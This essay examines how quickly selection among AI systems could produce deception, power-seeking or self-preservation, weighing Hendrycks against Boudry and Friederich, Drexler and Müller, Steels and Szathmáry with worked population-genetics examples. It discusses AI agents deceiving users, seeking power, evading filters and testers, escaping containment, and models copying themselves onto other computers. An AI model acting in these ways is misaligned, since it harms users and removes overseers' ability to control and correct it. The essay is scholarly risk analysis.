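# How many generations of selection it takes to build complex goal-directed traits

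## What the question asks and why it has no single answer

Evolution by natural selection occurs when some members of a population leave more copies than others and the copies resemble their parents, so the make-up of the population changes. Biologists use it to explain eyes, immune systems and the ability of some animals to outwit one another. The process does not depend on DNA, so several writers have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which companies and users copy, modify and discard. These writers ask whether selection among AI systems would produce drives for survival or power, or a habit of deceiving people, and how long that would take.

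Writers on this question give very different answers. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects competition between companies and between militaries to favour AI systems that deceive people and gain power. He argues that selection depends on the number of generations rather than years, and that millions or billions of AI generations could fit into a human lifetime. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that a desire for self-preservation or dominance has to come either from programmers or from "thousands of generations of blind selection", in which no person or other agent chooses which variants leave copies. Boudry does not mean the figure to be precise, and in *What Does AI Want?* he speaks of millions of rounds. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on an online forum for AI safety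 research, starts from a trained model instead. It treats the model as a mixture of patterns of computation and examines which of them gain influence because of the behaviour they cause. Selection may have little left to build if training has already put the relevant patterns there.

Some of this disagreement is about facts, and some comes from confusing selection that creates a strategic trait with selection that favours one that already exists. This distinction comes up in *The Selfish Machine?* when Boudry and Friederich consider an objection to their own view, that a clever AI agent might hide its selfish aims to survive selection by humans. They answer that such deceptive intentions "already seem to presuppose selfishness". The objection may still describe a real danger, but it does not explain where the selfish agent came from.

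### What selection needs

The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the standard statement of the requirements for evolution by natural selection in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals must differ (variation). The differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential fitness, where fitness is roughly the number of copies an individual leaves). Offspring must also resemble their parents in the respects that matter (inheritance). If some deer in a herd run faster, faster deer have more fawns, and their fawns tend to be fast too, the herd will get faster.

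Hendrycks argues that AI development meets all three of Lewontin's conditions, and Boudry and Friederich do not really contest this. They object that the conditions are so easy to meet. The conditions can hold wherever the variants come from and whoever or whatever does the selecting, so a breeder who keeps only the tamest puppies meets them as fully as a drought does. If a population of AI systems meets them, some traits will spread in it, but which traits spread, and after how many generations, depends on much else.

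### Generations and traits

A generation is one round of copying with inheritance, after which some variants leave more copies than others. A bacterium splitting in two is a clear example. For AI systems, the term is unclear unless we specify what is being copied, which might be a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), a prompt, or a behaviour that one agent picks up from another.

A complex trait needs several parts working together, so an organism loses it if one part is missing. The usual example is the eye, which can't form a sharp image without its lens or its retina. In *Evolution*, a commentary on experiments with self-copying computer programs, Barton and Zuidema (2003) similarly describe complex systems as ones whose function requires many interdependent parts.

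A goal-directed trait is a disposition to reach an outcome by different routes as circumstances change. A rat shows one when it finds its usual path to food blocked and takes another. A moth that repeatedly flies into a lamp does not, at least with respect to the lamp. The distinction is less clear than these examples suggest. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) contrasts researchers who attribute goals wherever that helps to predict behaviour with researchers who look for distinct states inside a model, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Any count of the generations such a trait took to evolve therefore depends partly on the test the experimenters chose.

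A strategic trait is a goal-directed trait that works through the responses of others. A house seller acts strategically when they hide how badly they need the money and change their story when the buyer looks doubtful. This definition excludes much of what biologists call deception. The common cuckoo lays eggs that other birds mistake for their own, but an egg's markings do not change when the host grows suspicious. The speed at which mimicry evolves is therefore poor evidence of how quickly scheming would evolve.

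Boudry defines deception more narrowly, as sending false information to benefit the sender's own survival or reproduction. This requires a feedback loop in which the deceiver's future copies depend on the result. Under that definition, a language model that misleads people only because it learned to from human writing is not deceiving anyone, however skilfully it misleads them. The definition is coherent, but it settles much of what one would like to find out, because it rules out in advance any deception without a history of selection or something like one. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), two biologists and an AI scientist, hold that deception gives AI systems leverage over humans whether it evolved or emerged from training. When the origin of a trait is in dispute, a definition based on behaviour is preferable because it leaves that origin open.

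### Three tasks under one name

"Evolving a trait" can refer to three tasks of very different sizes.

The smallest change selection can make is to spread a trait that some members of the population already have, without building anything new. Suppose a few bacteria in a colony carry a gene for resistance to an antibiotic. When a doctor gives the antibiotic, the other bacteria die, and soon nearly every cell carries the gene.

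A larger task is to recombine or strengthen existing parts. Breeders who selected sugar beet for more sugar ended up with plants sweeter than any they had started with, but the machinery for making and storing sugar was already there.

The largest task for selection is assembling a trait that no member of the population has, when some of its parts are missing too. Barton and Zuidema call complex systems "vanishingly unlikely" to arise purely by chance. They describe Darwin's explanation, which is that selection establishes a series of variants, each fitter than the one before. This works efficiently if such a series exists, but otherwise the explanation fails or needs to be supplemented.

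Deception by AI agents could fall under any of these. Perhaps some agents already mislead their users when it helps them, in which case competition only has to spread the habit. Perhaps agents can model what a user believes, plan, and write false sentences, but do not yet combine these abilities to conceal anything. Or perhaps they lack the abilities themselves. Boudry's estimate of thousands or millions of rounds is for building a drive from scratch, and would be a strange one for spreading a drive that already exists. Hendrycks's scenario begins with the easy case, in which some companies loosen an agent's rule from "don't break the law" to "don't get caught breaking the law" and the market spreads this variant. Later in the scenario, agents become manipulative, power-seeking and self-preserving, which could be much harder to produce.

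### The Price equation

George Price, a population geneticist, published an equation in the early 1970s that separates the spreading of a trait from its introduction. In words, the change in a population's average for some trait has two parts. One arises because individuals with more of the trait leave more copies, or fewer. The other arises because copies differ from their parents. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) labels these parts selection and transmission. In the symbols that the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, uses:

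w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is an individual's value for the trait and w is its fitness. A bar means the population average, and Δ means the change from one generation to the next. Cov(w, z) is the selection term, the covariance between fitness and the trait. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, negative when they tend to leave fewer, and zero when there is neither tendency. E(w Δz) is the transmission term. It multiplies each parent's fitness by the average difference between that parent and its copies, then averages the results over all parents. Frank stresses that this term includes everything the selection term leaves out, whatever the cause.

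Suppose there are 100 agents and one deceives. The deceiver has z = 1 and the others have z = 0, so the average is 0.01. The deceiver leaves two copies, every other agent leaves one, and all the copies are faithful, which makes the transmission term zero. Average fitness is 101/100, or 1.01. The covariance is the average of w times z minus the product of the two averages, or 0.02 − (1.01 × 0.01) = 0.0099. Dividing by 1.01 gives a change of about 0.0098, so the share of deceivers rises from 1% to about 1.98%. Counting the agents directly gives the same answer, since two of the 101 are now deceivers. If the advantage lasts, the ratio of deceivers to the rest doubles every generation. Deceivers become a majority in the seventh generation and pass 99% in the fourteenth.

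Without the deceiver, every agent has z = 0, and the covariance of fitness with a constant is zero, however many copies a deceiver would have left. Only the transmission term can introduce the trait, and it does so when a copy deceives although its parent did not. If each of the 100 agents leaves one copy and one of those copies deceives, then E(w Δz) is 0.01 and the share of deceivers rises from 0 to 1% in one generation.

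The equation applies however that copy came to differ, whether through a random error, a developer's change to the training data, or an AI system designing its own successor. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Kenneth Harris (2026) calls the transmission term the "mutation term". He expects self-design to be strongly directed, with descendants that may have little in common with their parents even after one generation. If that is right, the transmission term could produce in one step changes that random mutation produces slowly or never.

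Transmission can also remove a trait. If retraining removes the habit from one of the deceiver's two copies in the earlier example of 100 agents, the selection term is still 0.0099, but the transmission term is now −0.01. The deceivers' share ends at 1 in 101, slightly below the original 1 in 100. An observer who looked only at which agents left more copies would have predicted that the share would roughly double.

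None of this gives the number of generations a complex trait takes to evolve. Frank states that the equation in its general form does not contain enough information to follow a population through many rounds of selection. Critics have dismissed it as a tautology, and Frank accepts the word in the sense of an exact mathematical equivalence. The equation accounts for change over one generation. Predicting change beyond that requires knowing which new variants can appear next, and past selection affects that.

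Deception might require both keeping track of what a user believes and being ready to say something false when that helps. If the readiness appears in one of every 1,000 copies, whatever the parent is like, and only one agent in 100 tracks beliefs, the combination appears in about one of every 100,000 copies. But people like assistants that understand them, so the tracking would spread until every agent had it, and the combination would then appear in about one of every 1,000 copies. Selection would not have acted on deception, since no agent had deceived, but it would have made deception a hundred times more likely to appear. Philosophers disagree about whether to call that creating the trait. Similarly, in Harris's model, the long-run outcome depends on how well a program's line of descendants can keep producing successful designs, and the program's own immediate fitness can be a poor guide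 to that.

### What sets the number of generations

Barton and Zuidema ask how long a particular structure takes to evolve. They say that answering this requires knowing which variants can evolve from which others and how fit each variant along the way is, and that population genetics alone does not provide this information. The time depends mostly on five conditions.

One is whether the intermediate steps bring any reward. Let each of two parts arise in one of every 1,000 copies. If the first part pays off by itself, it spreads, and the second then needs only another thousand copies or so to turn up. If neither part is any use without the other, both arrive together about once in a million copies. (The wait is shorter if agents with one useless part survive long enough to gain the other.)

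The starting material decides which of the three tasks selection faces, and language models are hard to classify. *Persona selection model*, a post by the AI company Anthropic, points out that learning to predict text involves learning to produce realistic dialogue between people, who bargain and conceal things. *Instrumental succession* argues that apparent self-preservation in AI systems is better explained as mimicry of their training data than as a disposition of their own. Both could be true, and selection can still act on mimicry that adjusts to its audience.

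The answer also depends on the source of variation. Boudry and Friederich cite a rate for cells with a nucleus of at most one mutation per ten billion base pairs each time the DNA replicates, and they note that nobody has established what would count as a mutation in AI systems. It might be a copying error or a deliberate change by designers, and it might be a small edit or a complete redesign. A process that uses knowledge of what is likely to work can avoid many of the failed variants that random error produces.

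The number of generations needed depends on population size, because a larger population makes more copies per generation. A change that occurs once in 1,000 copies takes about ten generations to appear, on average, among 100 agents that leave one copy each. Among 100,000 such agents, it appears about a hundred times in the first generation. Small populations also lose useful variants by chance. If only one agent deceives and it leaves no copies for some unrelated reason, the trait disappears even if deception was an advantage.

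Finally, selection has to keep pushing in the same direction. Boudry and Friederich observe that a gradual build-up of selfishness in AI systems would have to continue over many generations without provoking an effective response from the designers at any stage. In the example of the 100 agents, suppose the ratio of deceivers to the rest doubles in one generation and a crackdown halves it in the next. The ratio then returns to 1 to 99 every second generation, so deceivers are no more common after a million generations than at the start.

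## The view that drives for survival and power need long blind selection

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems evolve by natural selection in Lewontin's minimal sense. They deny that this gives us reason to expect selfish systems, because people currently do the selecting and mostly want the opposite. They call a system selfish if its unconditional goals include its own continued existence, regardless of what its designers want.

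They first accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection, saying it has little theoretical importance in biology. They reply that he is generalising from wild organisms when he says that selection tends to make organisms selfish. A wild animal that tries to stay alive and find food will nearly always leave more descendants (bees that die defending their hive are a familiar exception). But when a breeder decides which animals have offspring, pleasing the breeder can matter more.

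### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith to describe how AI development differs from evolution in the wild. Godfrey-Smith treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree and places each evolving population in a "Darwinian space" with a separate axis for each feature. One axis is how faithfully offspring copy their parents. Another is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, roughly whether a small change to an organism usually makes only a small difference to its fitness. Others are how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than luck, and how far reproduction depends on specialized cells, such as eggs and sperm.

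Typical cases of natural selection have plenty of variation, accurate but imperfect copying, and a fairly smooth fitness landscape. Empires are a marginal case. Strong ones grow and weak ones shrink, but an empire rarely has a clear moment of birth from a parent. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they copy themselves without mutating.

AI development differs from typical cases of natural selection. Developers borrow ideas from rival companies, so a new model inherits features from many sources, not only its predecessor. They also make large redesigns, whereas organisms mostly change by small steps. Boudry and Friederich give most weight to foresight. Engineers use it to propose variants they expect to work, and people then use it to decide which variants to keep. The second use matters more in their view, because an intelligent selector changes what selection favours even when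 the variants are random.

We can't tell from a population's place in this space how many generations a trait will need. Some departures from the typical case should make evolution faster. Suppose one company's agents are good at planning and another's are good at tracking what users believe. If the companies borrow from each other, the next generation can have both abilities, whereas two separate lineages would each have to develop the missing one. A less Darwinian population is therefore not necessarily slower to evolve, nor is it necessarily harmless. Boudry and Friederich need a narrower claim about who does the choosing and what they choose.

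### The domestication argument

Biologists usually define domestication by control of reproduction. If people decide which animals breed, the animals are domesticated, and if the animals escape and regain that control, they are feral. House cats fall somewhere in between, since most of them choose their own mates. Applied to AI, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People control which AI systems get copied.
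2. People choose systems that are helpful and obedient.
3. When people choose in this way, a drive for survival or power does not help a system to get copied.
4. So selection will not favour such drives.

Boudry and Friederich argue that people control the selection of AI systems. They point out that people decided what to build and what to release, and that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Boudry makes the same point about the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system in which coding agents rewrite their own code and the more successful versions produce further versions. The process is largely automatic, but Boudry notes that people chose the coding tests that determine success.

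The claim about helpfulness rests on what companies, customers and regulators want. When a chatbot encourages suicide or tries to break up a user's marriage, its developer hurries to retrain it. Military competition need not change this, since a government that wants killer robots still doesn't want them to turn on it. Commercial competition doesn't have to make products more dangerous either. Boudry and Friederich give the example of aviation, where airlines compete fiercely and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they think are unsafe. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures at the airline and contributed to its bankruptcy.

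Boudry and Friederich use dogs as their main example of what such selection does. Owners usually kill dogs that attack people, or at least stop them from breeding, so most breeds are friendly. Fighting dogs are an exception that also fits the argument, because people bred them to be aggressive. Boudry and Friederich note that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". An army that selects AI systems for lethality domesticates them, in this sense, as thoroughly as a company that selects them for politeness.

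The aviation example works because everyone can see a plane crash, so passengers can punish the airline. But customers can't punish a company for a drive that hasn't affected them yet, and they may even prefer the product if the drive makes it work better. The argument therefore depends on people being able to notice the traits they want to avoid, or on those traits not coming bundled with traits they like. Most of the objections below concern one of these two conditions.

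Domestication also does not easily remove instincts that animals already have. In a plain-language account of Boudry and Friederich's argument, Boudry says that cattle, sheep and pigs still kick and bleat in distress after thousands of years of breeding because their wild ancestors had an instinct for self-preservation. He thinks that AI systems need not have any trace of it. This is reasonable if they start with no such tendency, but if training on human writing gives them one, the livestock example suggests that it may be hard to remove.

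### Where the generation counts come from

Boudry gives two figures for how long blind selection would need: thousands of generations in one essay and millions of rounds in another. He presents the higher figure as one he and Friederich had already acknowledged in their paper, but the paper doesn't contain it. The paper says only that we should expect AI systems with animal-like agency if they compete in a truly Darwinian way for "many generations".

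If AI systems went through one generation an hour, a thousand generations would take about six weeks and a million would take about 114 years.

Boudry offers little evidence for either figure. Just before giving the lower one, he discusses chess computers. People have selected these for playing strength for decades, and they now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control. This is some evidence that ability can grow without a desire for dominance, but it doesn't show how long blind selection would take to produce one, because nobody has put chess programs through blind selection. Chess is also a rather easy case. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that a chess program has no conception of what it is or how it affects the world, and that developers will have strong incentives to build systems that have one.

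The large numbers may also be based on the virus that causes COVID-19. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", and Boudry replied that the virus came from a lineage that had been evolving in the wild for hundreds of millions of years. But the age of a lineage is a poor measure of how long any one trait took to evolve. For example, mammals have existed for some 200 million years, but that doesn't show that a polar bear's white fur took that long to evolve.

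Boudry also mentions Tierra, a digital environment in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. He lists parasitism and deception among the results. He doesn't say how many generations these took, though that number would bear on the question much more directly than chess does. Müller and colleagues advise voicing speculation about the timescale "with restrained confidence", and this is fair advice for both sides.

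The domestication argument does not depend on how many generations selection takes. If people consistently select against selfish drives, those drives will be no closer to evolving after a million generations than after ten. The number matters only if people lose control of copying or accidentally favour the drives through their choices.

Boudry's two options, direct programming or long blind selection, also leave out a third. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to survive and gather resources, because it can't achieve the goal otherwise. If that is right, the behaviour could appear without any selection for it. Boudry and Friederich put this thesis outside the scope of their paper. Boudry argues against it in *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, published by Human Progress, saying that the goals of properly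 designed AI systems are conditional and under outside control. His generation counts depend on that separate argument being right.

### Drexler on what machine learning selects

Boudry draws support from the engineer Eric Drexler, who independently reached similar conclusions. In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler (2026) asks what survives or fails to survive in machine learning. In biology, whole organisms live or die. Every living thing descends from ancestors that all survived long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation is a precondition for any other ability an animal has.

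Machine learning has no such chain. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors on a task. Researchers keep the architectures that learn efficiently, the training procedures that reliably give useful models and the datasets that produce the behaviour they want. No one at any of these levels selects a system for preserving itself. Unlike a failed organism, which leaves nothing behind, a poor intermediate state of a model still contributes, because the next adjustment starts from it.

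Drexler adds that it is often unclear what the surviving individual would be. A single product may use dozens of models, starting them as needed and stopping them seconds later. Many copies of a model can also share what they learn through common updates, so the knowledge outlasts any single copy. He expects such systems to act when given a task, and not to have projects of their own by default.

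The point about parameters is correct, but it doesn't rule out self-preservation in short-lived agents. Boudry and Friederich note, following Richard Dawkins, that animals' bodies are too short-lived to be what selection preserves, and that genes are better candidates because copies of them persist. Genes for self-preservation spread through their effects on those bodies. Similarly, training could preserve parameters that make a short-lived agent guard its access to a server if doing so improves the agent's score, even if nobody selects for survival itself.

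Drexler accepts that reinforcement learning (training by reward), imitation of goal-directed people and some choices of architecture can all lead to self-preserving behaviour. He calls this "contingent" agency because it depends on conditions that developers can change. He also distinguishes doing something well from wanting to do it, since training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play. He concludes that organism-like drives do not emerge by default and that developers can build very capable systems without them. To support the second claim, he needs only to show that some safe designs exist. Hendrycks worries about a separate question, whether companies under competitive pressure would choose those designs.

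### The exchange with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make almost the same distinction as Boudry and Friederich. In their "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria and control reproduction, while in their "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment. Like Boudry, they expect uncontrolled evolution to be dangerous, but they think breeding can go wrong too. Boudry responded with a commentary in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that condensed his essay on the brooms, and they published a reply.

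One objection is that AI developers select for cognitive capacity, the advantage that has let people control other species. A figure in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, contrasts this with farming, where selecting for more milk or larger ears of corn doesn't make the cow or the corn any better at escaping. Boudry replies, citing the chess computers, that being cleverer does not by itself give a system any incentive to escape.

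Ability and motive are different, as he says, but selection can spread a motive that nobody wants if it helps with something people do want. Suppose that 10 of 100 agents seek power. Because extra access is useful, 8 of those 10 finish a hard task, while only 45 of the other 90 do. Users make two copies of each agent that finishes and one copy of each agent that fails. The power-seekers leave 18 copies and the others leave 135, so the power-seekers' share rises from 10% to almost 12%, even though users selected only for finished tasks. Chess programs have never faced this kind of selection, because a program can't win more games by gaining access to a server. Whether power-seeking helps AI agents with their work is an empirical question that neither side's analogy settles.

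Müller and colleagues also object that Boudry and Friederich seem to assume central control. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its weights), so hobbyists, businesses and criminals all take part in selection. A company may select for docility, and a platform may then select the same model for holding users' attention or evading filters. Boudry answers that having many breeders is normal. Thousands of people shaped medieval crops and dog breeds without a central plan, often without much thought. He thinks this variety of aims makes AI systems less likely to all converge on one selfish type. If someone breeds an AI system for crime, he adds, the harm comes from human intentions, much as it does when tobacco companies make cigarettes more addictive.

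This is a good answer to the claim that many selectors amount to blind selection, but a weaker answer to the worry about dangerous traits. Variety lowers the chance that every lineage becomes dangerous but raises the chance that at least one does, and for self-copying software one may be enough. The comparison with tobacco shows who is to blame, but knowing that doesn't make a system that someone has bred to evade filters any easier to control.

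Finally, Müller and colleagues argue that people can evaluate complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Boudry agrees that this is probably true and carries some risk, but says that all breeding had the same limitation until recently. Dog breeders knew nothing about genes and still got the dogs they wanted. But he and Friederich had already discussed how potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous varieties because a dormant gene had become active again. People discover fairly quickly that a potato is poisonous, whereas a trait that appears only in rare circumstances could pass through many rounds of selection before anyone noticed it.

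In the example of the power-seeking agents, testers could hold the share at 10% by removing just 3 of the 18 copies, so even partial detection can help a lot. But the testers would tend to remove the three that were easiest to spot, and the remaining 15 would pass on whatever had helped them to escape notice. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns more generally in its summary that unless control of reproduction is perfect, it selects most strongly for traits that help to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. As evidence on the other side, Boudry points out that AI companies retrain models that appear to deceive (he attributes the appearance to imitation of human text), and that newer models have scored better on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Domestication should produce this pattern, but so would selection for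 models that do well on tests, so the scores alone can't show which view is right.

### AI systems that copy themselves

Boudry's reassurance depends on people keeping control of copying. He agrees that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could evolve selfish and dominant traits, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He thinks such a release will probably happen at some point, by accident or through malice. In that case he accepts the comparison with antibiotics, since attempts to wipe out feral systems would favour those hardest to find.

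Boudry doesn't expect this to end in catastrophe. Computer viruses have circulated for decades, some built to alter their own code, and defenders have kept up well enough to prevent a disaster. Parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He expects a similar arms race, with obedient AI systems helping to hunt down the feral ones, and thinks it very implausible that one self-improving system would win suddenly and permanently. Müller and colleagues are more worried about the timing, citing experiments in which AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions.

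It may be hard to tell when people have lost control, because domestication comes in degrees. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, say that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to use in regulation until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. For instance, an agent that copies itself to a rented server whenever its owner's budget allows is under human control in one sense and reproducing by itself in another.

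Boudry and Friederich think that intelligent AI systems that escaped human control might plan their own evolution, deciding which features to develop and which to discard. They see no reason to expect this to be any more blind than selective breeding by humans. But their case for expecting docile AI rested on people choosing docility. If AI systems choose instead, the outcome depends on their preferences and need not take thousands of generations to appear.

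## The view that competition among AI systems will build such traits

Hendrycks doubts that people will go on selecting for docility once competition rewards something else. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He uses "selfish" for behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. On this definition, an AI system that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. Boudry and Friederich reserve the word for systems whose unconditional goals include their own survival. Selection may not have to build any new trait to produce selfishness in Hendrycks's sense, so it could appear many generations before a drive for survival, or without one.

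### Hendrycks's argument step by step

He begins with Lewontin's conditions. AI systems vary because companies fit them to different jobs and give them different goals and rules. They inherit traits, in a loose sense, because developers modify earlier systems and agents imitate one another. Even a model trained from scratch inherits the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before.

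AI systems also differ in how widely people copy them. A system has an advantage if it is useful, merely appears useful, or is hard to switch off. Hendrycks imagines two systems, one easy to deactivate and the other tightly integrated into daily operations, and expects the second to last longer. The second system doesn't need a drive for survival, since it may be hard to remove only because an engineer connected it to the payroll.

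In the next step of the argument, a company checks its agent's work carefully at first, but drops the checks to save money after months without needing to correct anything. It then gives the agent vaguer tasks, access to bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that refuse to do this fall behind their competitors. As evidence, Hendrycks points out that people could inspect the rules in Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, whereas later deep-learning systems are more capable and much harder to understand. Developers have clearly given up some transparency for performance, but neither kind of chess program had any drive to survive.

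Finally, Hendrycks argues that agents with weaker constraints will usually outcompete others. An agent willing to break the law when nobody will catch it has all the options of a law-abiding agent and some extra ones. It may seldom use them, but it gains when it does. He expects agents that manipulate people to do better still, and agents that also seek power to do best. But extra options help only if the agent uses them well. An agent that misjudges the risk could cost its owner a large fine, and the owner might then switch to a more constrained agent. Competition should therefore favour weak constraints mainly where violations are hard to detect or the fines are small.

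These steps all concern the direction of selection. The argument that selection will be fast relies on a separate claim, that AI generations are short. Hendrycks suggests that AI systems could modify their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour, while a human generation takes decades.

### The missing estimate

Hendrycks says how many generations might be available but does not estimate how many it would take to produce a selfish drive. At a thousand generations an hour, Boudry's million rounds would take about six weeks, so Hendrycks and Boudry could agree on the number of generations required and still disagree about the danger. But a modification counts as a generation only if some variants then leave more copies than others, and markets can take a long time to sort good products from bad. If companies replaced their agents every three months according to how much money each had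 made, a million rounds would take 250,000 years.

One of his examples of fast evolution is the web browser, which went from showing static pages to supporting video and extensions within a few decades. Engineers designed those features, so while the example is good evidence that designed variants can spread quickly, it is poor evidence about how long blind selection takes to find something new.

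Hendrycks also cites a theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher, which he summarises as the claim that the rate of adaptation is proportional to variation. A version of it follows from the Price equation if the trait z is fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so selection raises average fitness by Var(w)/w̄ each generation. Suppose again that deceivers leave two copies and other agents leave one. When half the agents deceive, the variance is 0.25 and the average is 1.5, so average fitness rises by about 0.17. When all of them deceive, the variance is zero and selection can't raise the average. More variation therefore means faster change only until the population has used it up, and the theorem can't be used to predict when the next useful variant will appear.

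Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, do work out how long adaptation takes, in a simple model. Each individual chooses between two actions, and those that choose the wrong one leave no offspring. Which action succeeds varies at random from one generation to the next. If action A succeeds with probability p, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run is one whose members each choose A with probability p. (A lineage that always chose A would die out the first time A failed.) A lineage that chooses A with some other probability f loses growth, and the average loss per generation, in logarithmic units, is

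p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Suppose p is 0.7 and nearly everyone chooses at random, so f is 0.5. The loss is then about 0.082, so the ratio of the best lineage to the others typically grows by 8 or 9% per generation. If the best lineage starts as 1% of the population, it takes about 56 generations to reach half. If it starts as one in a million, it takes about 168.

Lo and Zhao conclude that Darwinian adaptation can take arbitrarily long when the best behaviour starts out rare. In the example, though, making that behaviour ten thousand times rarer only triples the wait. If no lineage has it at all, selection can't produce one that does, because inherited behaviours are fixed in the Darwinian version of the model.

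They compare this with two other versions. In one, individuals learn and pass on what they have learned, so adaptation no longer depends on the few who happened to start with the right behaviour. In the other, agents also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. This last version adapts fastest of the three when learning is effective enough. But if the test measures the wrong thing, generating more variants leads the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner.

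This supports a better argument about speed than the one Hendrycks makes. AI systems that design their successors might need far fewer generations, which would matter even if each generation took months. But the behaviour in this model is a single probability, which learning can adjust a little at a time. A trait that works only when several parts are present could take much longer, even with learning.

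### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. The abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. Müller and colleagues think such evolution may happen soon. Boudry points out that they don't claim it is already happening, whereas he reads Hendrycks as claiming that it is.

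*Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a Brighter Side of News article about the paper, lists several examples of its breeder scenario, in which people stay in control. Researchers have used repeated variation and selection to improve prompts for language models. In another project, AutoML-Zero, evolution started from basic mathematical operations and produced short programs that rediscovered central ideas of machine learning. Selection assembled something new in that case, using a score that people had chosen.

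In the ecosystem scenario, nobody scores the systems, and whatever is best at persisting and spreading becomes more common. The main precedent is Tierra, a digital environment of self-copying programs. Some programs evolved into parasites that skipped the resource-intensive steps of copying and took what they needed from their neighbours. Hosts then evolved resistance, and parasites of the parasites followed. Müller and colleagues regard selfish behaviour as the default outcome when multiplication, heredity, variation and selection occur together in an ecosystem. This claim, too, concerns the direction of selection, not how many generations it takes. Becoming a parasite by leaving out work that neighbours already do may also be easier than acquiring a new ability.

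Their warning doesn't depend on AI systems acquiring drives. Cyanobacteria had no goal of harming other microbes when they filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet hostile to earlier life. In its summary of the paper, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research argues that an efficient self-copying system would sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive. If so, a very simple replicator could be dangerous long before any AI system had evolved a strategic trait. That would be a good reason to prevent such replicators, but it isn't evidence that scheming ones will evolve soon.

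How close the ecosystem scenario is depends partly on whether AI systems can reproduce without help. According to the news account, the paper describes two thresholds that AI has not yet crossed, since people still maintain the systems and deployment rules still limit open-ended evolution. In one of the self-copying experiments that Müller and colleagues cite against Boudry, language models got onto other computers by exploiting weaknesses in them. Müller and colleagues add that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". The models' ability to copy themselves, which would be the starting point for evolution in the wild, did not have to evolve in that experiment.

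Rana and Singh suggest checking whether a system of agents can create new instances, whether its prompts, memories or code persist from one instance to the next, whether these can vary, whether anything selects among the variants, and whether the system has access to the outside world. A regulator could use this list to tell whether evolution has become possible, but it would not help much in predicting how many generations a particular trait would take to evolve.

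### Borrowing parts that already work

Müller and colleagues expect AI evolution to be fast partly because an AI system could borrow or adapt working code instead of waiting for useful changes to arise at random. The Brighter Side of News reports that they compare this with horizontal gene transfer in bacteria, in which a cell takes in genes from a cell that is not its parent. An AI system might copy a routine from public code or add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. It could also reason about which code would help it survive or copy itself, which bacteria cannot do.

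*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) describes a software version of the same idea. When an agent can't solve a problem, it finds a suitable tool, such as a calculator or a database interface, in a registry and loads the tool's description into the text it is working from. It gains the ability immediately and loses it when it releases the tool. This works only for tools that someone has already written.

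The same is true of genes. Suppose there are 1,000 lineages of bacteria, and each would take a million generations on average to evolve a certain gene by itself. With transfer, a typical lineage gets the gene after one of the 1,000 has evolved it, which takes about 1,000 generations on average, and a plasmid has brought it a copy. Nearly all the lineages save an enormous amount of time. But transfer saves no time for the lineage that evolved the gene, and to explain how that lineage evolved it, we would still need to know what the steps were and whether each brought any benefit. Transfer can also help with invention by bringing together useful parts from different lineages, but then the origin of those parts needs explaining.

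AI systems can use much of what people have already invented. If a programmer has published a routine for copying files to a rented server, AI systems do not need generations of selection to develop one. It is less clear that an AI system could borrow a drive for survival so easily. A calculator works in much the same way for any agent that can call it, but a habit of hiding mistakes works only in a model that can recognise what its user would regard as a mistake and adjust when the user becomes suspicious. An adapter might add the habit, but most of the skill would have to come from the model itself.

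### Containment and antibiotic resistance

Müller and colleagues compare partial control of AI systems to antibiotics, which select for resistant bacteria. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they write that imperfect containment of an evolving organism is "bound to undermine its own efficiency". The HUN-REN Centre's summary therefore recommends that human control over the reproduction of AI systems be "absolute and complete".

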